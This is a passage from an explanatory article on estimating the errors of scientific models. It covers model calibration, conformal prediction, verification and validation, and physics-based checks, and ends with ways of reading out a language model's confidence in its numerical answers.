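| 11 | 0.562 | 0.029 | 3 times the uncertainty |
| 31 | 0.570 | 0.017 | 5 times |
| 91 | 0.571 | 0.012 | 7 times |

With more data, the estimate converges on a wrong value and its error bar shrinks, so, as O'Hagan writes, "we become more sure of these wrong values."

Adding $\delta$ makes predictions within the tested range correct, and they improve with more data. The error bar on $\beta$ becomes much wider, which better reflects the uncertainty, but the estimate still misses the true value, even with more data.

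The reason is that any value of $\beta$ fits perfectly if $\delta$ makes up the difference. The real machine produces 1.18 units of work at an effort of 2, and 2.17 at an effort of 4:

| $\beta$ | $\delta$ at $x=2$ | $\delta$ at $x=4$ | Total at $x=2$ | Total at $x=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 (true) | −0.12 | −0.43 | 1.18 | 2.17 |
| 0.57 | +0.04 | −0.11 | 1.18 | 2.17 |
| 0.50 | +0.18 | +0.17 | 1.18 | 2.17 |

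Even unlimited measurements would determine only the totals. The choice of $\beta$ matters outside the tested range, because no data constrain $\delta$ there and the prediction reverts to the simulation's output. At an effort of 6, the line with $\beta = 0.57$ gives 3.42 and the line with the true value gives 3.90, while the real machine produces 3.00.

Separating the two terms requires information from outside the measurements. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, recovered the true efficiency only after they gave the discrepancy a realistic shape in advance. For this machine, O'Hagan required the discrepancy to be zero and flat at zero effort and to become more negative as effort grows, as someone who understands friction would expect. *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019) finds that every method of this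 type needs an assumption like this to estimate the constants accurately.

Newer methods still need an assumption, though a different one. Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, tried to recover a constant whose true value was 2.5. With Kennedy and O'Hagan's method, the typical error was 0.49 with 11 measurements and 0.54 with 61. Li and Xiong's method reduced it to about 0.01. Their method assumes that the discrepancy has a known average over some region, zero by default, and in this test the true discrepancy did average zero. In another test, they deliberately set the wrong average, and the estimates stayed close to the true value. That is encouraging, but it comes from an invented example with a simple discrepancy.

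The original Kennedy-O'Hagan method needs no such help if the only aim is prediction within the tested range. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (Tuo and Wu, 2017) supports this with a theoretical analysis, and *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) reports that many researchers still regard the method as the gold standard for this purpose.

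The discrepancy term can also reveal structural error. No value of $\beta$ makes $\delta$ zero at every effort, so enough measurements would show that the straight line is wrong. The motor model would pass this test, because its wrong constants reproduce the measured current and speed exactly.

### Distance from the data and disagreement between networks

A Gaussian process can also replace the simulation altogether. It treats the unknown function as a random curve whose values at nearby inputs are correlated. A common formula for the correlation between the values at $x$ and $x'$ is

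$$k(x,x') = \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{\rho^2}\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the distance over which the curve can change appreciably. After exact measurements at several points, the variance of the prediction at a new point $x$ is

$$v(x) = \sigma^2\left(1 - \mathbf{k}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{K}^{-1}\mathbf{k}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the typical size of the curve's variations, $\mathbf{k}$ contains the correlations between the new point and the measured ones, and $\mathbf{K}$ contains the correlations among the measured points. With a single measurement and $\rho = 1$, the error bar is zero at the measured point, 0.63σ at a distance of 0.5 and 0.93σ at a distance of 1.

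The measured values do not appear in the variance formula. They matter only when the user estimates $\sigma$ and $\rho$, so once those are set, the error bar depends on how far the new point is from the data. This works well for smooth functions and badly for shocks. The gas in the earlier example has a density of 4 at x = 0.4, a density of 1 at x = 0.6 and a shock somewhere between. With $\rho = 1$, $\sigma = 1.5$ and an average density of 2.5, the Gaussian process predicts 2.5 at the midpoint with an error bar of 0.02, but the true error is 1.5. A smaller $\rho$ would widen the error bar at the shock, but also in the smooth regions where the predictions are good.

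Deep ensembles apply the weather ensemble idea to neural networks. The user trains several networks on the same data from different random starting values and uses the spread of their predictions as the error bar. When the training data underspecify the model, the networks can disagree on new inputs, and the user can treat that disagreement as a warning. For example, disagreement among the 50 image networks of D'Amour and colleagues would probably have shown that the pixelated images were unfamiliar.

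The networks can also make the same error. If none of them can locate the shock, they should all predict a density near 2.5 at the midpoint, and their agreement would not reveal the error. In practice, they smear a shock at least slightly differently, so they usually still disagree somewhat.

### A guarantee about the average

In conformal prediction, the user sets aside some cases with known answers, measures the model's error on each, and uses those errors to set the width of the intervals around later predictions. The method makes no assumption about how the model works or how its errors are distributed.

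With 99 such calibration cases, the 90% interval for a new case is the prediction plus or minus $q$, where $q$ is the 90th smallest absolute error among the calibration cases. If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its absolute error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than $q$. For $N$ calibration cases and a desired coverage of $1-\alpha$, the rank of $q$ is $(1-\alpha)(N+1)$, rounded up.

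Pathik's intervals for corrosion rates come from this method. In one held-out group, 52 of 59 measured rates fell inside their 90% intervals, close to the expected 53. The intervals are wide. For a predicted rate of 1 mg per square centimetre per day, an interval of average width runs from about 0.3 to 2.0. Pathik calibrated them by ordinary cross-validation, which can place tests from one laboratory in both the fitted and the held-out data, so the result is weaker evidence that the intervals would hold for a new laboratory. The data also come only from metal in still salt, and Pathik warns that they cannot reproduce the effects of flow and temperature differences in a working plant.

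The guarantee also applies only on average over all cases. Suppose that 90 of the 99 calibration cases are smooth flows with errors below 0.1, and that the other nine contain a shock and have errors above 1. The 90th smallest error is then the largest of the smooth ones, so every interval is less than 0.1 wide on either side. These intervals contain the truth for almost every new smooth flow and for no flow with a shock. If one flow in ten has a shock, the overall coverage is

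$$0.9 \times 100\% + 0.1 \times 0\% = 90\%$$

The guarantee holds, and the intervals fail every time the physics changes.

A user who can recognise the shock cases in advance can calibrate them separately, given enough examples of each type. A 90% interval needs at least nine shock cases. With exactly nine, the rule picks the ninth smallest error, which is the largest. With eight, the rule would still need a ninth error, so only an infinitely wide interval keeps the guarantee.

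### Calibrating particle collisions region by region

Physicists encountered this problem in surrogates for Large Hadron Collider simulations. To simulate collisions, they need the scattering amplitude, which determines how likely each outcome is. The full calculation can take minutes or hours, while a trained network, the surrogate, takes microseconds. *Local Conformal Predictions for Calibrated Surrogates* (Dubey, Bahl and colleagues, July 2026) tested error bars for collisions that produce a Z boson and one or two gluons.

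One of their networks predicts both the amplitude and its own error bar $\sigma$. For each example, training minimises

$$\frac{(\text{error})^2}{2\sigma^2} + \log\sigma$$

A larger $\sigma$ reduces the first term and increases the second, so the best value of $\sigma$ is the typical size of the error at that point. For collisions with one gluon, the network's error was typically around one part in 100,000, but its error bars were much less reliable. Intervals meant to contain the true amplitude 68% of the time contained it 100% of the time when the combined mass of the products was below about 200 GeV. Above 600 GeV, where training examples were scarce, they contained it less than 50% of the time in places.

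Standard conformal prediction corrected the overall coverage but worsened it at high masses, because the method multiplies every error bar by the same factor. Most of the 5,000 calibration cases had low masses, where the error bars were too long, so the factor shortened every error bar, including the high-mass ones that were already too short.

Dubey and colleagues then developed a local version called FALCON. They chose ten windows along the mass range, ran 100 new exact calculations in each, and found the correction each window needed. FALCON interpolates between these corrections and adds a final conformal step that restores the overall guarantee. Coverage stayed close to 68% across the mass range until there were too few collisions to measure it reliably.

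The improvement required 1,000 additional exact calculations, some in the region where the surrogate was failing. Ten calculations per window were too few for stable local coverage. The researchers also had to know that mass was the right quantity for defining the windows. In a variant with windows defined by both mass and angle, coverage dropped above about 1,100 GeV, where they had placed no window.

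### One long step and two short ones

Lakshmanan and Chopra's surrogate for shock flows, from May 2026, produces its error map without calibration cases or additional exact calculations. They trained the network to predict the gas at several intervals, up to 64 time steps ahead. It can therefore reach the same moment in two ways, with one jump of 64 steps or two jumps of 32. The error map is the difference between the results:

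$$\hat e(s,T) = \left\lVert f(s,T) - f\bigl(f(s,T/2),\,T/2\bigr) \right\rVert$$

where $s$ is the starting state, $T$ the interval and $f$ the network.

With the true equations of motion, one jump over the whole interval leads to the same state as two successive jumps of half the length. For the network, suppose every jump has an error of at most $\varepsilon$ and a small difference between two states grows by at most a factor $L$ over half the interval. The single jump is then wrong by at most $\varepsilon$. The two short jumps are together wrong by at most $(1+L)\varepsilon$, because the first error can grow by a factor $L$ before the second is added. The two results therefore differ by at most $(2+L)\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $L = 1.5$, the limit is 0.035, so a difference of 0.2 would mean one of the assumptions has failed. At a shock, no finite $L$ applies, and large differences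 can appear.

Lakshmanan and Chopra tested how well the average of the map picks out the quarter of cases with the largest errors. Besides shock flows, they used chemical reaction fronts and a ball bouncing in a box. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over predictions 16, 32 and 64 steps ahead:

| | Reaction fronts | Shock flows | Bouncing ball | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error map, original network | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
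| Error map, average of three retrained networks | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Deep ensemble of three networks | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

The paper's claim that the map outperforms deep ensembles is based on results from the original network. Averaged over the retrained networks, the two methods tie overall, and the ensemble does better on shocks. The map's clearer advantage is that it needs one trained network instead of three. Both methods are much better than slightly altering the input and measuring how much the prediction changes. On shock flows, that approach scored between 0.09 and 0.38, meaning larger changes tended to go with smaller errors.

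The map is useful for choosing which predictions to replace. The researchers sent the quarter of cases with the highest values to the exact solver and kept the network's predictions for the rest, which reduced the average error at 64 steps by between 43% and 52%. Choosing a quarter at random would have reduced it by 25%. The combined system was slower than the network alone, and only about three times as fast as the exact solver.

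The map fails when the errors have another cause. For a ball with gravity and bounciness far outside the training range, the AUROC at 32 steps averaged 0.43 over the retrained networks, slightly worse than chance. Lakshmanan and Chopra attribute such failures to miscounted bounces, which don't necessarily make the long and short jumps disagree.

Another of their experiments shows that agreement between the two results does not prove they are accurate. They trained networks only to make the long jump match the two short ones, without using the correct answers. The mismatch fell by a factor of about a million, but the predictions did not improve. The networks had learned to return their input unchanged. One long jump then gives the same result as two short ones, so the error map would be blank everywhere.

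### What survives of step 2

Conventional models do give some signal about their errors, so step 2 is false if it means that they give none. Weather ensembles have roughly the right spread, conformal intervals have the promised average coverage, and a surrogate can rank its own errors well enough to identify which cases need an exact calculation. A language model would add little if it only matched these signals.

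A narrower version of step 2 is still true. Most of these estimates take the form of the model as given or assume that new cases resemble past ones, and some do both. In the simulation of a falling ball without air resistance, varying the drop height between 95 and 105 m gives an ensemble of impact speeds from 43.2 to 45.4 m/s, far from the real speed of 33.6 m/s. A surrogate trained on this simulation could have perfect conformal coverage of the simulation's answers and still be wrong about the real ball. Its long and short jumps could also agree exactly, because free fall without air is self-consistent.

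Real measurements improve the estimate of the simulation's error, but that estimate can fail outside the conditions measured. Suppose an engineer drops the ball from 99 heights spread evenly between 80 and 100 m and applies conformal prediction to the simulation's errors. The 90% interval then extends about 10.4 m/s on either side of the prediction and contains about 90% of the speeds in further drops from those heights. It accurately reflects the size of the simulation's errors there, but doesn't explain their cause. For a drop from 300 m, the simulation predicts 76.7 m/s and the ball lands at 39.5 m/s, an error more than three times the 10.4 m/s margin.

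Fitting a constant could even hide the cause of the error. If the engineer treated gravity as adjustable and fitted it to the drop from 100 m, the model would match that drop perfectly with gravity set to 5.7 m/s². Anyone who knows that gravity is 9.8 m/s² would see the mistake, but that knowledge comes from outside the model and its data.

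## How scientists check whether a model captures the physics

Setting gravity to 5.7 m/s² makes the falling-ball simulation match a single drop, but its physics is still wrong. For a drop from 300 m, it predicts an impact speed of about 58 m/s instead of 39.5 m/s. To catch such mistakes, modellers separate fitting constants from two kinds of check, verification and validation.

### Solving the equations and choosing them

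In verification, a modeller checks whether the program solves the chosen equations correctly, for example by refining the grid or the time steps. In parameter fitting, the modeller adjusts constants until the output matches measurements. Engineers often call this calibration, but it is unrelated to the calibration of stated confidence. In validation, the modeller compares the fitted model with separate measurements to check whether its equations are suitable for the intended use. A NASA (2026) handbook defines validation as determining how accurately a model represents the real world "from the perspective of the intended uses".

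*Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the steps with a model of the Humboldt Glacier in Greenland. The modeller first verifies the program on simple problems with known solutions, then fits the friction between ice and ground to measured surface speeds. Next, the modeller validates the fitted model by testing whether it predicts recent movements of the grounding line, where the ice begins to float. The model's purpose is to predict how much ice the glacier will have lost by 2100. At each step the physics becomes more complex and the data scarcer, and there are no data for checking the 2100 prediction.

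Babuška and Oden (2006), in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, argued that modellers can carry out verification with high confidence, and that validation is the main bottleneck. For neural networks, verification is difficult too. Refining a simulation's grid should reduce its error at a known rate, but Jakeman and colleagues point out that most networks have no known rate of improvement as they grow or train on more data. They also warn against confusing validation with cross-validation, which estimates a network's accuracy on data similar to its training data.

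### What agreement with data can establish

*Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argued that nobody can show a model of a natural system to be true. Natural systems are open, meaning that models always describe them incompletely. A groundwater model needs the properties of the rock everywhere, but geologists measure them only at scattered boreholes, and drilling enough holes to fill the gaps could change the flow. If a prediction fails, the main equations may be wrong, or the assumptions that fill these gaps may be. Even a correct prediction doesn't prove the model true, because a different model might have predicted the same result, or two errors might have cancelled.

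It is a logical fallacy to infer that a model is true because its prediction was correct. If a model predicts that the water table will fall by 2 m and it does, the model could still be wrong, because the water table could have fallen for another reason. Oreskes and colleagues conclude that agreement with observations can only partly confirm a model. Agreement makes the model more likely to be true, especially when the observations are numerous and varied, but cannot make it certain.

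They acknowledge that this applies to every scientific hypothesis, so the logical point alone cannot separate good models from poor ones. They also observe that hydrologists often fit a model to half of their data and test it on the other half. The model usually does badly on the test, so the hydrologists adjust its constants again, and the second half of the data becomes part of the fitting.

The main reply is that modellers should test whether a model is adequate for a purpose, rather than whether it is true. *Model Evaluation* (2020) points out that modellers usually know from the start that some of their assumptions are false. A model is adequate for a purpose if a given kind of user, applying it in a given way and in given circumstances, is very likely to achieve a stated goal. For a storm-surge model, the goal might be to predict whether the sea will rise above a dangerous level in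 the next 48 hours. Forecasters can test this directly by checking a sample of such predictions. Errors that cancel out do no harm here, provided they cancel reliably.

This reply is convincing when users can sample the situations they care about, but nobody can do that for the Humboldt Glacier in 2100 or a breach at a particular nuclear reactor. Engineers could instead test a model of drifting radioactive material on other substances in other places, but success over flat ground would be weak support for using it in hilly country. Evaluators would still need some reason to think the model will hold under new conditions, which is why the mechanism still matters in these cases.

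Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, makes a related argument about neural networks. If a network predicts 95% of its test cases correctly, a user who expects a 5% error rate in the future assumes that future cases will resemble past ones, and nobody can list in advance every circumstance in which they won't. Newton's laws passed tests for over two centuries before physicists found where they fail. Moreover, for any possible next value, some model fits all the past data and predicts that value. Scorzato concludes that successful predictions alone never justify trust in a model.

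In Scorzato's view, traditional science earns more trust because it explains many phenomena with few assumptions. Gravity has to have the same value in a falling ball, a pendulum and a satellite orbit, so a value of 5.7 m/s² counts as a failure even if it fits one experiment. A neural network's weights don't have to stay the same across tasks, because developers retrain them for each new one. HLRS's blog review *Finally, a paper on the philosophy of error analysis in ML* objects that Scorzato leaves out cross-validation, the usual way of estimating a network's error. But it adds that cross-validation assumes independent cases from a single source, which supports Scorzato's main point.

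Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, takes the opposing view that users can trust a model without understanding its assumptions. Durán holds that belief in an algorithm's output is justified if the algorithm is reliable, and that evidence of this can come from outside the algorithm. Scientists trust microscopes because of the laws of optics used to build them, the skill of their users and the scrutiny of other scientists. For algorithms, Durán lists comparable evidence, including test results, the use of established theory and expert knowledge, and debate and replication.

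Durán and Scorzato agree that a model needs support beyond the accuracy of its predictions. One of Durán's examples is a 2016 network that sorted about 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals with an AUROC of 0.95. Durán considers its outputs unjustified despite the score because no accepted theory connects facial features to crime. Durán and Scorzato disagree about whether the support a model needs requires assumptions simple enough for people to examine.

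Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, sensibly accept that reliability can justify believing a prediction but deny that it can justify a claim about the mechanism.

### A pendulum on a straight line

A small weight on a light string of length $L$ swings back and forth with a period of

$$T = 2\pi\sqrt{\frac{L}{g}}$$

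if the swings are small, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². Suppose a data-driven model has seen only the periods at 0.8 m and 1.2 m, and draws a straight line through them:

$$T_{\text{line}} = 0.99\ \text{s} + (1.01\ \text{s/m})\,L$$

| Length | True period | Straight line | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0 s | 0.99 s | – |
| 0.1 m | 0.63 s | 1.09 s | +72% |
| 0.8 m | 1.79 s | 1.79 s | 0 |
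| 1.0 m | 2.01 s | 2.00 s | −0.5% |
| 1.2 m | 2.20 s | 2.20 s | 0 |
| 4.0 m | 4.01 s | 5.02 s | +25% |

The line would do well on held-out data from within the 0.8 m to 1.2 m range, where its error never exceeds about 0.5%. Whether this is accurate enough depends on the purpose. It would be fine for a playground swing, but a clock with a 0.5% error would gain or lose about seven minutes a day.

Such data can still reveal a wrong mechanism if the measurements are precise enough. The line is wrong by 0.01 s at 1.0 m, which a stopwatch error of 0.1 s hides when the experimenter times a single swing. Timing 50 swings reduces the stopwatch error to 0.002 s per swing, and the 0.01 s difference becomes visible if the experimenter also knows the length to the nearest millimetre. In-range tests miss a wrong mechanism when its effects are smaller than the noise, or when it has no effect on the measured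 quantities, as in the motor model that creates energy.

A measurement outside the range immediately shows that the line fails there. At 0.1 m, the line predicts a period of 1.09 s, but the pendulum takes 0.63 s. An out-of-range failure doesn't show which assumption is wrong, however, and even a good model fails somewhere. The pendulum formula, for example, treats the weight as a point. If the weight is a ball 5 cm across, the true period is about 1.2% longer than the formula gives at 0.1 m, but only about 0.01% longer at 1.0 m.

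In a blind prediction, the modeller commits to an answer before anyone has measured the result, so the model can't have been adjusted to fit it. Held-out data don't guarantee this. Scorzato notes that researchers who have merely read a paper based on certain test data may design their next network to suit those data.

Groundwater models often match past records well, but their blind predictions can still be wrong. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that compared old groundwater predictions with what later happened, and none of the models had predicted the future accurately. Five studies from more than thirty years ago are weak evidence of today's failure rate, but they illustrate why such failures are hard to interpret. Some models misrepresented the groundwater system, while in other cases the system itself had changed in a way the modellers had not foreseen, for example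 through a shift in climate.

### Checks that rely on known physics

Nobody has to time a pendulum to find out that the straight line is wrong. Suppose the period depends only on the length, gravity and the mass $m$ of the weight:

$$T = C\,L^a g^b m^c$$

where $C$ is a pure number. The left side is in seconds. On the right, only $m$ contains kilograms, so $c = 0$. Only $g$ contains seconds, as s⁻², so $b = -\tfrac{1}{2}$. The metres then cancel only if $a = \tfrac{1}{2}$, which leaves

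$$T = C\sqrt{\frac{L}{g}}$$

The line's starting value of 0.99 s does not fit this form, because it would have to come from another length or time in the system, and a simple pendulum has none. The argument doesn't determine $C$, so a formula with 6 in place of $2\pi$ would pass and give periods 4.5% too short. It also can't show whether the period depends on the size of the swing, because an angle has no units. A pendulum released from 90° takes 18% longer per swing than the formula predicts.

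A network has no readable formula whose units can be checked, but a user can still enter an extreme case for which the answer is known. A pendulum's period must approach zero as its string gets shorter, but the line gives about 1 s. The falling-ball simulation fails for very high drops, because the simulated speed keeps increasing with height, while a real object falling through air approaches a steady speed. Anyone who knows about air resistance could notice this before dropping a ball. Passing such a test shows only that the model is right at the extreme, and Oreskes and colleagues add that matching an exact solution does not show whether that solution describes the real system.

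Physical invariants allow a similar check in ordinary conditions. Consider a surrogate that predicts a frictionless pendulum's angle $\theta$ and its angular velocity $\omega$. The energy per unit mass,

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}L^2\omega^2 + gL(1-\cos\theta),$$

must stay constant, and a user can calculate it from the surrogate's output at every moment. A surrogate that creates energy fails. One that runs through the correct sequence of angles and velocities 10% too fast passes, because every state in the sequence has the right energy.

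A second check would catch it: $\omega$ must equal the rate at which $\theta$ changes. For a moving pendulum, the two checks together leave only the correct motion. If $E$ is constant and $d\theta/dt = \omega$, then

$$L^2\omega\frac{d\omega}{dt} + gL\,\omega\sin\theta = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\omega}{dt} = -\frac{g}{L}\sin\theta,$$

which is the pendulum's equation of motion.

The atmosphere has no such short list of sufficient checks. Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *PhysMetrics.Weather*, test machine-learned forecasts for conservation, for realistic variation at different spatial scales, and for dynamical relations. Lassen, Thomson and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations*, show why passing tests of this kind does not settle the matter. Let $F$ be the true rule for how the state of a system changes,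 and let $Q_j$ measure how far a candidate rule $\tilde F$ violates physical requirement $j$. The rules that pass every test in a set $J$ are

$$\mathfrak{F}_J = \{\tilde F : Q_j[\tilde F] = 0 \ \text{for every } j \in J\}$$

Adding a valid test can only remove wrong rules from this set, but the rules that remain may still be far from $F$.

Lassen and colleagues therefore added tests of particular processes. Experts chose quantities that describe large atmospheric waves and the winds high above the Arctic. The researchers used records from 46 winters to find which of these quantities predict how the circulation develops. They then checked whether three machine-learned weather models, Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and FengWu, preserved the same relationships. Each model departed from them differently, and the usual forecast errors did not reflect these differences. Unlike a check on energy, this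 method needs observations.

### Altering, comparing and reading models

Scientists can also test a mechanism by changing one part of the system and checking whether the rest responds correctly. On the Moon, where gravity is 1.62 m/s², a 1 m pendulum has a period of 4.94 s. The straight line has no input for gravity, so it still gives 2.00 s.

Researchers can test whether a weather model captures the physics by changing part of its simulated atmosphere and checking how the rest responds. *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (2023) describes adding a small local disturbance to the atmosphere in Pangu-Weather. In the real atmosphere, physics limits how signals spread from a disturbance, but nothing in Pangu-Weather's training explicitly prevents an immediate effect on the other side of the globe. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency*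 (2026) overwrites some variables during a forecast with values based on observations. Comparing the result with an unaltered forecast shows whether the other variables adjust as they should, for instance whether the wind responds to a change in pressure.

If theory determines the correct response, evaluators can run the test without new measurements. Otherwise, they may have to rely on judgement. *Model Evaluation* describes a study of water policy in the Rhine delta in which experts and local stakeholders judged whether altering the dikes in a model reduced flood damage by a plausible amount. A plausible response can still be wrong, particularly if the experts share the modeller's mistaken assumptions.

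Rival models are most useful for showing where to measure next. The curve $T = (2.01\ \text{s/m}^{1/2})\sqrt{L}$ fits the pendulum data as well as the line does and has one constant instead of two. The two differ by at most about 0.01 s between 0.8 m and 1.2 m, but by 0.45 s at 0.1 m, so one rough measurement at 0.1 m would be enough to choose between them. Until someone makes that measurement, the disagreement is a reason for users not to trust either prediction at that length. Agreement is less informative because models can share a flaw, as the networks in a deep ensemble can.

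Experts can also read the model itself. A climate model with a slab ocean treats the ocean as a layer of water without internal currents. *Model Evaluation* notes that anyone who knows this can tell, without running the model, that it can't be used to study how currents will change. Someone who reads the straight-line formula can likewise see that it leaves out gravity.

Experts need additional software to find out which inputs or internal features determine a neural network's prediction. Oh and Jin argue that even a perfect explanation of a perfectly accurate network would not show how the phenomenon works. Testing accuracy only compares the network's outputs with real outcomes, and the explanation describes only the network, so neither examines the mechanism in nature. For example, the pendulum line can be correctly explained as adding 1.01 s to the period for each extra metre, but real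 pendulums do not follow that rule. Such explanations can suggest hypotheses, but scientists need theory or experiments to confirm them.

### Which tests need new measurements

Some of these tests require measured outcomes, which do not exist when a user asks for a prediction about an untested alloy or an unbuilt aircraft. The others require only the model and some knowledge of physics, so a user can run them when the model makes a prediction. A model that judges its own answers would have to rely on this second group.

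| Test | New measurements needed? | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units and limiting cases | No | Missing quantities, impossible results at extremes | Wrong pure numbers, errors between the extremes |
| Physical invariants | No | Energy or mass from nowhere | Wrong behaviour that obeys the tested laws |
| Expert reading of the structure | No | Missing or unphysical parts | Whether nature works as the model does |
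| Changing a part of the system | Only if theory doesn't determine the response | Wrong or missing links between causes and effects | Errors that the evaluators share |
| Comparison with rival models | Only to decide between them | Conditions in which the prediction depends on the choice of model | Flaws common to all the rivals |
| Held-out data in range | Yes | The size of errors in familiar conditions | A wrong mechanism that fits those conditions |
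| Data out of range | Yes | A fit that does not extend | Which assumption failed |
| Blind prediction | Yes | Success that came from tuning to known answers | Whether the model was wrong or the system changed |

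## How a language model's confidence is read out and trained

Users need to express a language model's judgement of its own answer as a number before they can compare it with the outcome. Researchers have several ways of obtaining this number, and these can give very different values for the same answer. Suppose a user asks a model how fast a ball is moving when it lands, given that it falls from rest from a height of 100 m and has a terminal speed of 40 m/s. The correct answer is 33.6 m/s, and ignoring air resistance gives 44.3 m/s. In this example, an answer counts as right if it is within 1 m/s of the correct one. Strong current models should find this problem easy, so the model outputs below are hypothetical.

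### Probabilities of the digits

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or groups of digits. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Suppose each digit is one token, and the model gives a probability of 0.6 to the first "3" of 33.6, 0.7 to the second "3" and 0.2 to the "6". If the decimal point is certain, the probability of the whole number is the product:

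$$0.6 \times 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.084$$

This 8% is the probability of one exact string. Answers such as 33.5 and 33.7 would also be right, and the total probability of all answers that start with 33 is 42%.

The product also shrinks as a number gets longer, so researchers often average the logarithms instead. For $n$ tokens with probabilities $p_1$ to $p_n$, the mean negative log-likelihood is

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

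and a lower value means more confidence. It is 0.83 for all three digits of 33.6 and 0.43 for the first two. Ozawa and colleagues leave out the digits after the decimal point. Those digits have many plausible candidates whether or not the prediction is good, so they add noise. In their study of crystals, the measure tracked the errors only after fine-tuning.

Even with digits left out, a model appears uncertain if it divides its probability between 39.9 and 40.1. These values are almost equal but have no digits in common before the decimal point. *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (2026) describes a way to recover the whole distribution by allowing the model to generate only digit tokens and stopping it after a fixed number of them. With three digits, the probabilities of the thousand values from 00.0 to 99.9 then add up to one. A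 user can sum those from 32.6 to 34.6 to find how much probability the model assigns to speeds within 1 m/s of 33.6.

These probabilities describe which text is likely to come next. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why the probabilities tend to be well calibrated after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. If the model systematically gave too much probability to the responses it favours, scaling those probabilities down would reduce its training error, so training tends to remove this excess. But the probabilities are calibrated to the text, which can be wrong. If eight in ten worked solutions to such problems ignored air resistance and gave 44.3 m/s, a model that matched those frequencies perfectly would give that answer a probability of about 80%.

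Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Once the reasoning contains "44.3 m/s", the model is almost certain to repeat that number as its final answer, however doubtful the reasoning was. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. The probabilities of the answer tokens were far too high, with a calibration error of 0.36, but right answers still tended to get higher probabilities than wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.72.

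### Confidence that the model writes out

The simplest way to read out a language model's confidence is to ask the model for it. *From Critic to Confidence* (2026) distinguishes two versions of this method. In the first, the model gives its prediction and confidence in one response. In the second, the user asks for the confidence separately, after the model has given its prediction.

For a numerical answer, the user can ask for either an error bar or the probability of being within some distance of the truth. The two should agree, but nothing in the way a model generates text ensures that they do. If the model writes 33.6 ± 0.5 m/s and the errors are normally distributed, the speed should be within 1 m/s of the prediction about 95% of the time. If the same model gives a 70% chance of being within 1 m/s, the matching error bar would be nearly twice as long.

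A stated percentage is a token with a probability. *ConfTuner* (2025) reads the probabilities of all the whole numbers from 0 to 100 at the point where the model writes its confidence, which gives more information than the written number alone. For example, a model might give 50% probability to writing "90", 30% to "95" and 20% to "80". A user would probably see 90 in the reply, but the weighted average is 89.5.

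A model's stated confidence often fails to separate right answers from wrong ones because it is nearly always high. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, tested a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters on 1,500 questions from SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions. The model was nearly certain whether its answers were right or wrong, and its confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

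### Asking whether the answer is true

Another method is to show the model its own answer and ask whether it is true or false. The user ignores the written reply and reads the probabilities of the two possible words:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{True}) + P(\text{False})}$$

If the model gives a probability of 0.72 to "True" and 0.08 to "False" when shown 33.6 m/s, its confidence is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08), or 90%. The calculation leaves out the remaining 0.20, which belongs to other words.

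Anthropic researchers introduced this method in the 2022 paper *Language Models Mostly Know What They Know*, using models with up to 52 billion parameters. The results depended heavily on the prompt's format. The probabilities were well calibrated when the prompt contained solved examples and less so without them. The examples improved calibration more than the ranking of right and wrong answers. Replacing one option in a multiple-choice question with "none of the above" worsened both accuracy and calibration. It helped to show the model several of its own attempts before asking about one of them, perhaps because the alternatives made a doubtful answer look less obvious.

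The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. This worked well on the kind of question used in training. On new kinds of task, the predictions were still informative, but the probabilities were poorly calibrated.

Those results are old and may not hold for newer models. In Matta and colleagues' test, the true-or-false method had an AUROC of 0.60. The two studies show that good calibration in one format and on one set of questions is weak evidence about calibration in other formats or on other questions. They used different questions and models, so they do not show that the method has become worse.

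### Agreement among repeated answers

Language models choose their tokens partly at random, so a user can ask the same question ten times and count how often each answer appears. Suppose six replies give 33.6 m/s, three give 44.3 m/s and one gives 40 m/s. The user can then treat 60% as the model's confidence in 33.6 m/s.

Counting is harder when the same answer appears in different words. Replies of "33.6 m/s", "about 34 m/s" and "121 km/h" are different strings with practically the same meaning. To deal with this, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, first group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model can judge. The semantic entropy is then

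$$H = -\sum_{k} P_k \ln P_k$$

where $P_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, or the total probability that the model assigns to that group. The ten replies above have an entropy of 0.90. Ten identical replies would have an entropy of zero, and ten different ones would have 2.30.

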